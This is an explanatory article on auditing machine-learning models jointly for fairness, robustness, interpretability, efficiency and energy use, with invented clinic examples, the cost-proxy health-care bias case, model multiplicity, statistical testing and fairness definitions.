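# Evaluating machine-learning models beyond accuracy: how to audit fairness, robustness, interpretability, efficiency and energy use together

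## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Machine-learning models are computer programs that derive their rules from examples rather than getting them from a programmer, as ordinary programs do. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and hospitals to read X-rays. Language models, which learn from text, answer questions and increasingly carry out whole tasks. The usual measure of a model is its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right.

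An audit is a planned examination of a specific model or system against stated questions and pass marks, documented well enough for others to check. A joint audit looks beyond accuracy at five dimensions, which are fairness, robustness, interpretability, efficiency, and energy use and emissions. Auditors measure them together because a change that improves one can worsen another, and separate tests on different versions of a model can miss this.

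### How a model gets its accuracy figure

To build a model that detects a disease from blood tests, for example, developers start with the records of past patients. Each record holds the blood-test values (the input) and a label, ill or healthy. The developers split the records into a training set and a test set. A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the model's predictions closely match the labels in the training set. The developers then run the model on the test set, which was not used in training, and divide the number of correct predictions by the number of cases to get the accuracy. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right has an accuracy of 90%.

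A model needs to be tested on separate data because it could memorise its training records, score perfectly on them, and still be useless for new patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a test score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 90% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 88% to 92%.

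Independence is harder to ensure, especially for language models, whose training text may include the test itself. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from a programming-contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the earlier ones.

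Still, the single number served research well. In the mid-1980s, funders were wary of artificial intelligence because results so often fell short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, had a government institute build shared collections of recorded speech, and graded projects by how well their systems recognised it. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes the researcher Kenneth Church as saying that this made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The scores were easy to produce, and anyone could compete on them. *More than Marketing?* (2024) notes that clear goals and shared tasks also made it easier for newcomers to take part.

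The best-known case is ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, where the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Other researchers later built a new test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures do not. He adds that rankings have become less dependable for language models, partly because nobody controls those models' training data. Accuracy was therefore a good way to find the better of two methods, but anyone deploying a model also needs to know how accurate it will be on new data, which a benchmark score predicts poorly.

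### Two models, both 90% accurate

In a hypothetical example, a clinic tests two disease-detection models on the same 1,000 patients, 800 men and 200 women. One in five patients in each group is ill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and flagged (true positives) | 180 | 120 |
| Ill, but missed (false negatives) | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy, but flagged (false positives) | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy, and cleared (true negatives) | 720 | 780 |
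| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Accuracy among men | 90% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy among women | 90% | 80% |
| Ill women missed | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 78.75% |

The top four rows are each model's confusion matrix, which counts cases by their true and predicted results. Accuracy adds the two kinds of correct prediction and divides by the total, so it treats a missed illness and a false alarm the same. If the clinic counts a false alarm (a repeat test) as one unit of harm and a missed case (late treatment) as 20, Model A's errors total 480 units and Model B's total 1,620. If false alarms were the more harmful mistake, for example because they led to risky surgery for a harmless condition, Model B's errors would do less harm than Model A's.

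Balanced accuracy partly fixes this. It is the mean of the true positive rate (the share of ill patients the model flags) and the true negative rate (the share of healthy patients it clears), so the ill and the healthy count equally, whatever their numbers. The function *balanced_accuracy_score* in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, extends the idea to any number of classes by averaging the share of each class that the model gets right. Model B's two rates are 60% and 97.5%, which give a balanced accuracy of 78.75%. A program that declared everyone healthy would be 80% accurate at this clinic, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. However, balanced accuracy doesn't measure how errors are distributed among groups of patients. Model B misses four out of five ill women, but its score would be the same if its 80 missed cases were spread proportionally across ill men and women.

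Many models output a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes", as *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) points out. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer ill patients but raises more false alarms. Model A and Model B could be the same model with two different thresholds.

Those probabilities are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two more models are each right 90% of the time, but one reports 90% confidence in every prediction and the other reports 99%. The second is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies, so a doctor who relies on that 99% may skip a confirming test that the patient needs.

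### Three questions and five dimensions

For whom does the model work? This is the question of fairness, which concerns how a model's errors and benefits fall on protected groups, meaning people who share a trait such as sex or race. There are several competing formulas for it, and a plain comparison of accuracy can mislead. *Datasets* has a neat example from US census records of 1994, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A standard model is about 85% accurate overall, 91% on Black people and nearly 93% on women. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model favours them. Almost all the women and Black people in the data earned less than the cutoff, so "less" is nearly always the right answer. (Their base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is very low.)

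Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when its input changes, whether through random noise, a reworded question or a deliberate attack. It also covers distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The rebuilt ImageNet was meant to match the original, so the shift was mild, but models still scored lower on it.

Two dimensions concern the resources a model uses. Efficiency is how much computing the model needs for a given task, measured in time, memory or money. Energy use and emissions are the electricity it consumes and the greenhouse gases that result. Both depend on the hardware as well as the model, and emissions also depend on the local power supply.

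A model can use more energy even when its accuracy barely changes or it runs faster. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) reports examples of both. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a common efficiency technique, kept accuracy within 0.75 percentage points, but every such run used between 1.79 and 4.26 times as much energy on the graphics processors. With a different technique, one pairing of model and test ran 23.1% faster but used 15.3% more energy. These results come from a small set of models on particular hardware, so the ratios will not hold everywhere, but they show that running time is no substitute for measuring energy use.

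Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what drove a model's output. An explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually drove the output, and a plausible explanation may not be. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but did so by recognising chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains, so it worked less well for patients who had not yet been treated and still needed the diagnosis.

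In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of failure that understanding why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does. They add that interpretation methods must first produce reproducible, falsifiable claims that predict how the model will behave.

### What researchers measured, and what they skipped

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined how far research practice fell short of this wider view. They drew 200 papers from leading conferences held between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision (including medical images), and recorded which metrics each paper reported, where its test data came from and how it analysed the results. Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated a model.

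Accuracy and error rate were the most common family of metrics, used in 76 papers. In 175 papers the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used test data from a different distribution (some did both). Just 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Few papers broke down results by group or weighed accuracy against the resources a model consumed. None included a fairness analysis, although the field was well aware of the issue at the time.

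The more lasting part of their study sets out what a person must assume for accuracy to be good enough. It starts from what a user wants, which is to understand how the model will interact with its surroundings. The first assumption is that only future consequences matter, which excludes the energy already used in training and how the makers obtained their data. The next is that the surroundings consist only of inputs, predictions and correct answers, which excludes explanations, human users and the energy the model uses when it runs.

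Judging a model only by its accuracy on a test set means ignoring the input once the prediction is made, so nobody can break results down by group or check how the model treats slightly altered cases. It also means assuming that every effect on every person fits on one numerical scale, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test data resemble the data in use. Hutchinson and colleagues identify eight gaps that result from these simplifications, and each of the five dimensions of a joint audit falls into one or another of them.

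They say that hardly anyone holds all six assumptions, but more sophisticated tests tend to drop only one or two. Some robustness tests, for example, drop the assumption that the test data resemble real use but still count all errors as equal. This seems to be the best argument for auditing the dimensions jointly, since five separate specialist tests could all miss the same problems.

That survey is now dated, and it covered published papers, not companies' private tests. Later counts suggest that habits have changed slowly. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a reference answer, which amounts to accuracy. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 31 papers that reported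 significance in the earlier survey also come to 16%, though the two teams sampled and counted differently. Bean and colleagues excluded articles solely about speed or energy, so their figures are no guide to how often those are measured. *Energy and Latency First* (2026) finds that reviews of deep-learning models for time series, such as sensor readings, still report accuracy without energy.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, gathered about 110 studies, published from 2014 to 2024, that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, gaming, commercial pressure, and tests that do not measure what their makers claim. Several complaints concern the five dimensions. Models that are biased or use a lot of energy have been able to reach the top of most leaderboards, there are hardly any tests of explainability,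 and readers can learn little from a benchmark score about how a model fails. The review cannot be used to estimate how common each problem is, because the team looked only for papers whose main subject was the flaws of benchmarks.

### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed test used to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka list its parts as a prediction problem, a standard dataset already split for training and testing, a metric and a public leaderboard. An audit instead starts with a particular model and a particular use. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that anyone about to adopt a model wants to know whether it is good enough and whether it beats the alternatives. A leaderboard helps with the comparison, but whether the top model is good enough for a particular clinic depends on that clinic's patients and on how much harm a missed case would do there, which leaderboards don't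 record.

Even a perfectly sound score does not by itself justify acting on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on educational testing theory, argue that a rule for turning scores into decisions should also reflect the real benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat subgroups fairly, and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system, such as schools teaching to the test. Adding more metrics is not enough to meet these requirements. HELM, for example, scores language models on many tasks and several metrics, but it still gives every model the same test.

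Auditors can reuse benchmark data that resembles the cases their model will handle, but they have to base the pass marks on how the model will be used. The clinic in the invented example might well reject Model B for missing 32 of 40 ill women, then accept the same model with a lower decision threshold, even if its rank on an accuracy leaderboard did not change.

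## Setting the audit question and designing one experiment for all dimensions

Auditors start with the model's use, because the pass marks depend on it. Before testing, they name the decision the model informs and the people it affects, check that the model predicts the right thing, choose metrics, write down pass marks, and freeze the system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards agency, similarly starts with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then moves on to running the tests and reporting the results.

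### The decision and the people it affects

An audit question should name an action, as in "Should the clinic use this model to decide who gets a confirming test?" Auditors can work out from that question which errors matter and which patients they would harm, whereas "Is this model good?" is too vague to answer. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates needs high recall (the true positive rate), while one who mainly wants to weed out unqualified applicants needs high precision (the share of flagged candidates who are suitable), so the same tool could pass one employer's audit and fail the other's.

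The people a model affects are often not the people who buy it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They also want to know who controls the system, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest a decision. A welfare agency may save money with a model by shifting paperwork and appeals work onto applicants, and Ragnedda and Ruiu would count that burden as part of the system's performance.

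Asking those people can change which dimensions come first. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Respondents had to trade off aims such as fairness, privacy, correct results and resistance to manipulation, and their answers depended heavily on the decision. In three of the four settings they preferred a human decision-maker, an option that a comparison of models leaves out. These results are a good reason to ask a particular hospital's patients what they want. They are a poor guide to those patients' views, because the companies in the survey were invented and one question involved a bias in favour of brunettes.

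### Does the model predict the right thing?

A predictive model's target is the quantity its developers train it to predict. The target is often a stand-in, because what matters to the decision is hard to measure. If the stand-in is poor, the model can pass every later test and still do harm.

The best-known case comes from American health care, where many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used product had given to 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th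 percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs that year ($5,147 and $4,995 on average at the median score). An auditor who checked calibration by race against the model's own target would have found very little wrong.

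Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the model's scores with a measure it had not been trained to predict, the number of active chronic illnesses in each patient's health records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients received less care and cost $1,801 a year less on average, so a model that predicted cost correctly would underestimate how ill they were.

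The researchers simulated selection without the gap by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The rise to 46.5% came from a simulation, not a retrained model, although Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-scoring 3% of patients were 14.1% Black if the target was total cost, 21.0% if it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the one in the simulation.

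The developers had reasons to use cost as the target. Cost data are plentiful, the programmes exist partly to save money, and an actuarial society's comparison of ten such products also used cost to measure accuracy. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, while a random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, with the rest of the model unchanged, reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

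Auditors can copy this method by finding a second measure of what the decision is meant to achieve, one the developers did not train on, and comparing it across groups of people who have the same score. Sometimes no such measure exists, or it exists for only some people. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. When the measure is missing or partial, auditors should report that nobody has verified the target.

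### Metrics and pass marks

The next step is to turn each dimension into a metric with a pass mark. The clinic in the earlier example might settle on these:

| | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Share of ill patients flagged | At least 80% |
| Fairness | Difference in that share between women and men | At most 5 points |
| Robustness | Drop in that share on samples from a second laboratory | At most 3 points |
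| Interpretability | Cases where removing the blood value that the explanation ranks first changes the score more than removing a random one | At least 90% |
| Efficiency | Time per patient on the clinic's own computer | At most 2 seconds |
| Energy use | Electricity per 1,000 patients, whole computer | At most 100 watt-hours |

The figures are invented, and another clinic could defend different ones. Somebody responsible for the decision should write them down before anyone sees a result, because people otherwise tend to argue for whatever tolerance suits the model they already like.

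This happens at American lenders, which have tested credit models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. They found that firms nearly always decided case by case how much performance to give up for a fairer model, and that staff responsible for performance fought over it with staff responsible for fairness. One interviewee described modellers who rejected an alternative scoring 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee said that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, and asked why a loss they accept in that case should matter when the aim is to reduce discrimination. Agreeing on a tolerance in advance makes it harder to apply two standards, though firms still have to decide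 how large a loss to accept.

A pass mark also needs a rule for uncertainty. A cautious rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the right side of the mark. Model A in the earlier example flagged 180 of 200 ill patients, or 90%, with an interval of roughly 85% to 93%, so it clears the 80% mark. It missed 10% of ill women and 10% of ill men, but the test set contained only 40 ill women, so the true difference could be about 10 points in either direction. The clinic would need more data to show that the model meets its 5-point mark.

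Plans sometimes have to change, for instance when a scoring rule turns out to mark correct answers as wrong. The International Network advises evaluators to record any change to their procedure, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

### Freezing the system people will use

Auditors then hold constant everything that can change the model's outputs or the time and energy it uses. For a classifier, this includes the weights (the internal numbers it learned in training), the number of bits used to store each one, the steps that prepare the input, and the decision threshold. For a language model, it also includes the prompt, the settings that control how it generates text, and any tools or documents it can consult. Auditors also keep the hardware the same, since a model takes different amounts of time and electricity on different processors.

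The frozen system has to be the one that people will use, because any of these parts can change the audit's result. The clinic's Model A and Model B, for instance, might differ only in their thresholds. Quantized models, which store their numbers in fewer bits, can behave differently from their originals and can use more energy, as the 8-bit runs described earlier did. For language models, the International Network recommends prompts and tasks that resemble real use, and notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model shows little about what that model can do. An audit that compares several language models can therefore treat each model and its intended prompt as one candidate and score all answers the same way.

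Measuring every dimension on this one system is just as important. Suppose one team tests fairness on a 16-bit research version, another measures energy on the 8-bit version meant for release, and a third tests robustness with a different threshold. Each figure may be correct, but no single system has all three results. A clinic that relied on the combined table would be choosing a system that nobody had tested on all three dimensions.

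Models that a company hosts on its own servers are harder to freeze, since the company may update them at any time. Auditors can ask for a fixed version, record the dates of their tests, and repeat some early cases at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

### Equally accurate models that differ in other ways

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. With a new seed, the same code and data produce a different model, often with almost the same accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the full set of nearly equally accurate models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Multiplicity also comes from how developers formulate the problem, which inputs they select, the training data and the type of model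 (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025).

Under the general definition in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a small tolerance on every chosen performance metric, but by more than a set tolerance on some other metric. For example, if the tolerances are one point for accuracy and five points for the gap between men and women, two models with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.4% and gaps of 2 and 9 points would qualify.

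Two models with the same 90% accuracy can disagree on as many as 20% of yes-or-no cases if they make their mistakes on different people. Models can also make identical predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions matched on every case, so comparing those predictions could not have shown that gender influenced one model while the other relied on factors such as income and tax history.

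D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean images did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

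They called such a training process underspecified, meaning that it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test set but behave differently elsewhere. This failure differs from learning a misleading clue in the data, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. If such a clue helps a model fit the data, one would expect every copy to fail in much the same way. Here the copies failed by different amounts, so some were better than others, but the usual test could not show which.

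D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical models. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition model differed in how evenly they performed across skin types. The team called this second result exploratory, and chance could explain the variation for most skin types. They proposed stating each required behaviour explicitly and writing a stress test that could show the model violating it. A joint audit does this for several dimensions at once through its pass marks.

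Better models may reduce part of the problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns clinical decisions, reports that models with more capacity give fewer conflicting predictions if the extra capacity also makes them more accurate. The 2020 results partly agree. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs, while pairs of a larger, more accurate model disagreed on only 6.4%. But copies of the larger model still disagreed on 25.3% of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

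The strongest recent evidence on fairness comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained part of a speech system with six random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The version that did best on the familiar recordings, which anyone choosing by the usual test would have picked, did worst on Common Voice.

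They then compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how coarsely the system summarises the audio. In a balanced grid of three seeds and three settings, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and the design choice for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, the design choice accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% respectively. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied removed most, but not all, of the seed's dominance. The study covers only one family of models and only English, so other systems may vary less. Still, a fairness gap from a single training run may be mostly luck, and readers can't tell this from the published figure.

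### Searching for a fairer model

Multiplicity also lets a developer train many models and keep the fairest of those that are accurate enough. Lawyers and researchers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and US discrimination law can make a firm liable for refusing one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the term strictly, requiring the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the original, and better in at least one of these respects. It also describes a statistical test of the hypothesis that no such alternative exists, which is useful because a regulator has only a limited sample of data.

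Few lenders search thoroughly. Most people Black and colleagues interviewed said their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few described training thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2%.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a stopping rule for such a search, which answers the common objection that it could go on for ever because the next model might always be fairer. The developer sets an accuracy threshold, then trains one model after another and keeps the one with the smallest difference between two groups' selection rates, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. If one more model costs *c* to train and a one-unit reduction in the difference is worth *b*, the search can stop once the expected reduction from another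 model is no more than *c*/*b*.

That expected reduction is unknown, so the method calculates an upper limit for it. It takes an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far and multiplies it by the gap that remains, since the improvement can't be larger than that. The chance shrinks as the search goes on. If the models are independent draws, the 100th has on average a 1 in 100 chance of being the best yet, though the method uses a more cautious figure. With 10 points remaining and a chance of at most 2%, one more model would bring an average gain of at most 0.2 points.

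Hays and colleagues tried this on three public datasets with three common types of model, training about 4 million models. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. These results are encouraging, but the models learned from samples of 3,000 records, and real lenders may have millions. Larger samples would probably make the models more alike and leave less to gain. The whole experiment also cost only about $165, whereas few organisations could afford to retrain a large language model 60 times.

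Such a search can go wrong in two ways. First, a search for fairness alone can select a fragile or power-hungry model, so in a joint audit every candidate must meet the other pass marks too. Second, choosing the model with the smallest measured gap favours measurements that are low by chance. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the 20 measured gaps will then be about 1.3 points on average, even though the chosen model is no fairer than the others. To get an unbiased figure, the developer has to measure the chosen model again on data that played no part in the choice.

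### One experiment for all dimensions

A joint experiment compares several candidate models and at least one simple baseline, such as a short scoring formula or the clinic's present procedure. If a large neural network beats the formula by half a point, the clinic may well prefer the formula, which its staff can read and any computer can run.

Auditors who can retrain the candidates should do so with several random seeds, to see whether one training method is better than another or only scored higher by chance. The model that the clinic will install must still meet the pass marks on its own measured results. If the auditors can't retrain a model, as with most commercial ones, their conclusions hold only for the version they tested. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so auditors need to repeat those tests as well.

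The number of seeds needed depends on the metric. Ginjala and colleagues looked at the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups. They estimated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio would take 5 seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. They warn that these estimates are good only to an order of magnitude because they rest on six runs, and they think no one will train as many as 94.

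The data should be split into three parts, for training, tuning and testing. Developers use the tuning data for every choice, including the threshold, the prompt and which seed to keep, and leave the test data alone until the system is frozen. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues limits how often its modellers may run an automatic bias check. It does so for legal reasons, because repeated runs could indirectly reveal customers' race and ethnicity. A limit also makes statistical sense, because a test's results become a little less trustworthy each time developers adjust the model in response to them.

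Candidates should also be close in accuracy before their other qualities are compared, or differences in those qualities may only reflect differences in accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues found that the ratio between the worst and best accent groups correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate. After they accounted for overall error, only 4% of the ratio's variation between seeds remained, compared with 81% for their main measure, the ethnicity gap. The ethnicity gap therefore captured something that overall accuracy did not. Auditors can set a band in advance, say one percentage point on the tuning data, and compare only the models within it. A candidate outside the band can still be the right choice, but auditors must then include its accuracy in the trade-off.

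Every figure needs a confidence interval. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which recalculates the metric on thousands of new test sets, each drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. If one person contributes several cases, the bootstrap should draw people rather than cases, because one person's recordings or X-rays resemble one another. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from which cases are in the test set. In the speech study, the error rate for Black speakers had a bootstrap interval 1.76 points wide, but differed by 4.68 points across random seeds. An audit should report test-set and seed uncertainty separately. NIST has tested more elaborate statistical models on the scores of 22 language models, and found that in many cases these methods measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

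Joint audits involve many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Four models make six pairs, which on five dimensions gives 30 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Ginjala and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Every result up to the last one within its limit counts as a finding. For p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count, whereas only the first would meet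 the Bonferroni limit of 0.01.

It also helps to name one main comparison beforehand and treat the rest as secondary, as Ginjala and colleagues did. Pass marks need different handling because, if a model must clear all of them, adding more doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass but raises the risk that a good one fails by chance.

Robustness tests can take up much of the computing. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged ImageNet photographs. The paper's first version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and bad weather, each at five levels of severity. That makes 75 corrupted copies of the test set, or 76 versions with the clean one. Testing four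 models with five seeds each takes 4 × 5 × 76 = 1,520 passes through the test set. At 50,000 images a pass, this comes to 76 million predictions, or about 21 hours on a machine that handles 1,000 images a second. The 20 training runs may well need more computing than the tests.

If auditors store each prediction with its confidence, the case number and, where known, the person's group, they can calculate accuracy, calibration and fairness gaps on both clean and corrupted images without running the models again. They could also decide beforehand to use only one level of corruption severity, which leaves 16 versions and 320 passes. They still need separate runs to measure energy use, because a model that processes thousands of images at once uses a different amount of electricity per image than one in a clinic that receives them one at a time.

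## Measuring fairness between groups

The clinic's fairness mark in the previous section compared the shares of ill women and ill men that a model flags, which is one of several ways to measure fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven proposed statistical criteria, and a model can meet some of them while failing others on the same patients. Auditors have to choose among them according to which mistakes do harm and to whom.

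### The main definitions

| Definition | What has to match | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Share of each group that the model flags | Jobs or places that groups should receive in proportion |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of real positives that the model flags | A flag brings help |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of real negatives that the model flags | A flag brings a penalty |
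| Equal precision | Share of flags that are right | Staff act on a flag without checking it |
| Calibration within groups | Each score and the share of real positives among people who get it, in every group | People read the score as a probability |
| Individual fairness | Predictions for similar people | People can agree on who counts as similar |

Selection-rate parity, also known as statistical or demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups, whether or not the predictions are right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks it suits employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. If base rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate parity. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches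 to Algorithmic Fairness* that a raw gap in selection rates can also come from a legitimate factor such as education. A model can also select groups at equal rates and still rank equally qualified people differently.

The two error-rate definitions, together called "equalized odds", compare people whose true outcome is the same. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) applies this comparison to hospitals. Each hour of delay in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lowers a patient's chance of survival, so an audit of a model that warns nurses of sepsis should compare the share of cases missed in each group. It should do so at a fixed alarm rate, because nurses who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

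For a model that predicts death in hospital, Roy and colleagues put calibration first, because doctors use the number itself when they talk to families about how far to take treatment. But an average calibration error can hide much larger errors in parts of the score range. When Roy and colleagues divided the scores in their synthetic data into ten bands, the error in each group's worst band averaged 34 percentage points, about five times the overall calibration error.

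Calibration is also a weak safeguard by itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants within each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk neighbourhoods. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness was also well calibrated for cost.

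Individual fairness compares predictions for individual people instead of group averages. In the usual version, set out in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), the difference between two people's predictions may be at most *L* times the difference between the people, where *L* is a fixed number. It is hard to define how different two people are, for example a nurse with a two-year career break and one without. A simpler version changes only the protected trait in a person's record and checks whether the prediction changes. Individual fairness can also conflict with the group definitions. A lender that sets a lower threshold for one group to equalise selection rates will approve one applicant and refuse another with the same score.

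### A worked example

Suppose a model flags people in two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real positives | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Real positives among people not flagged | 20% | 5% |

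The model has the same precision and true positive rate in both groups, but a real negative in Group A is four times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in Group B. The scores aren't calibrated within groups either, since unflagged cases have a 20% risk in one group and a 5% risk in the other.

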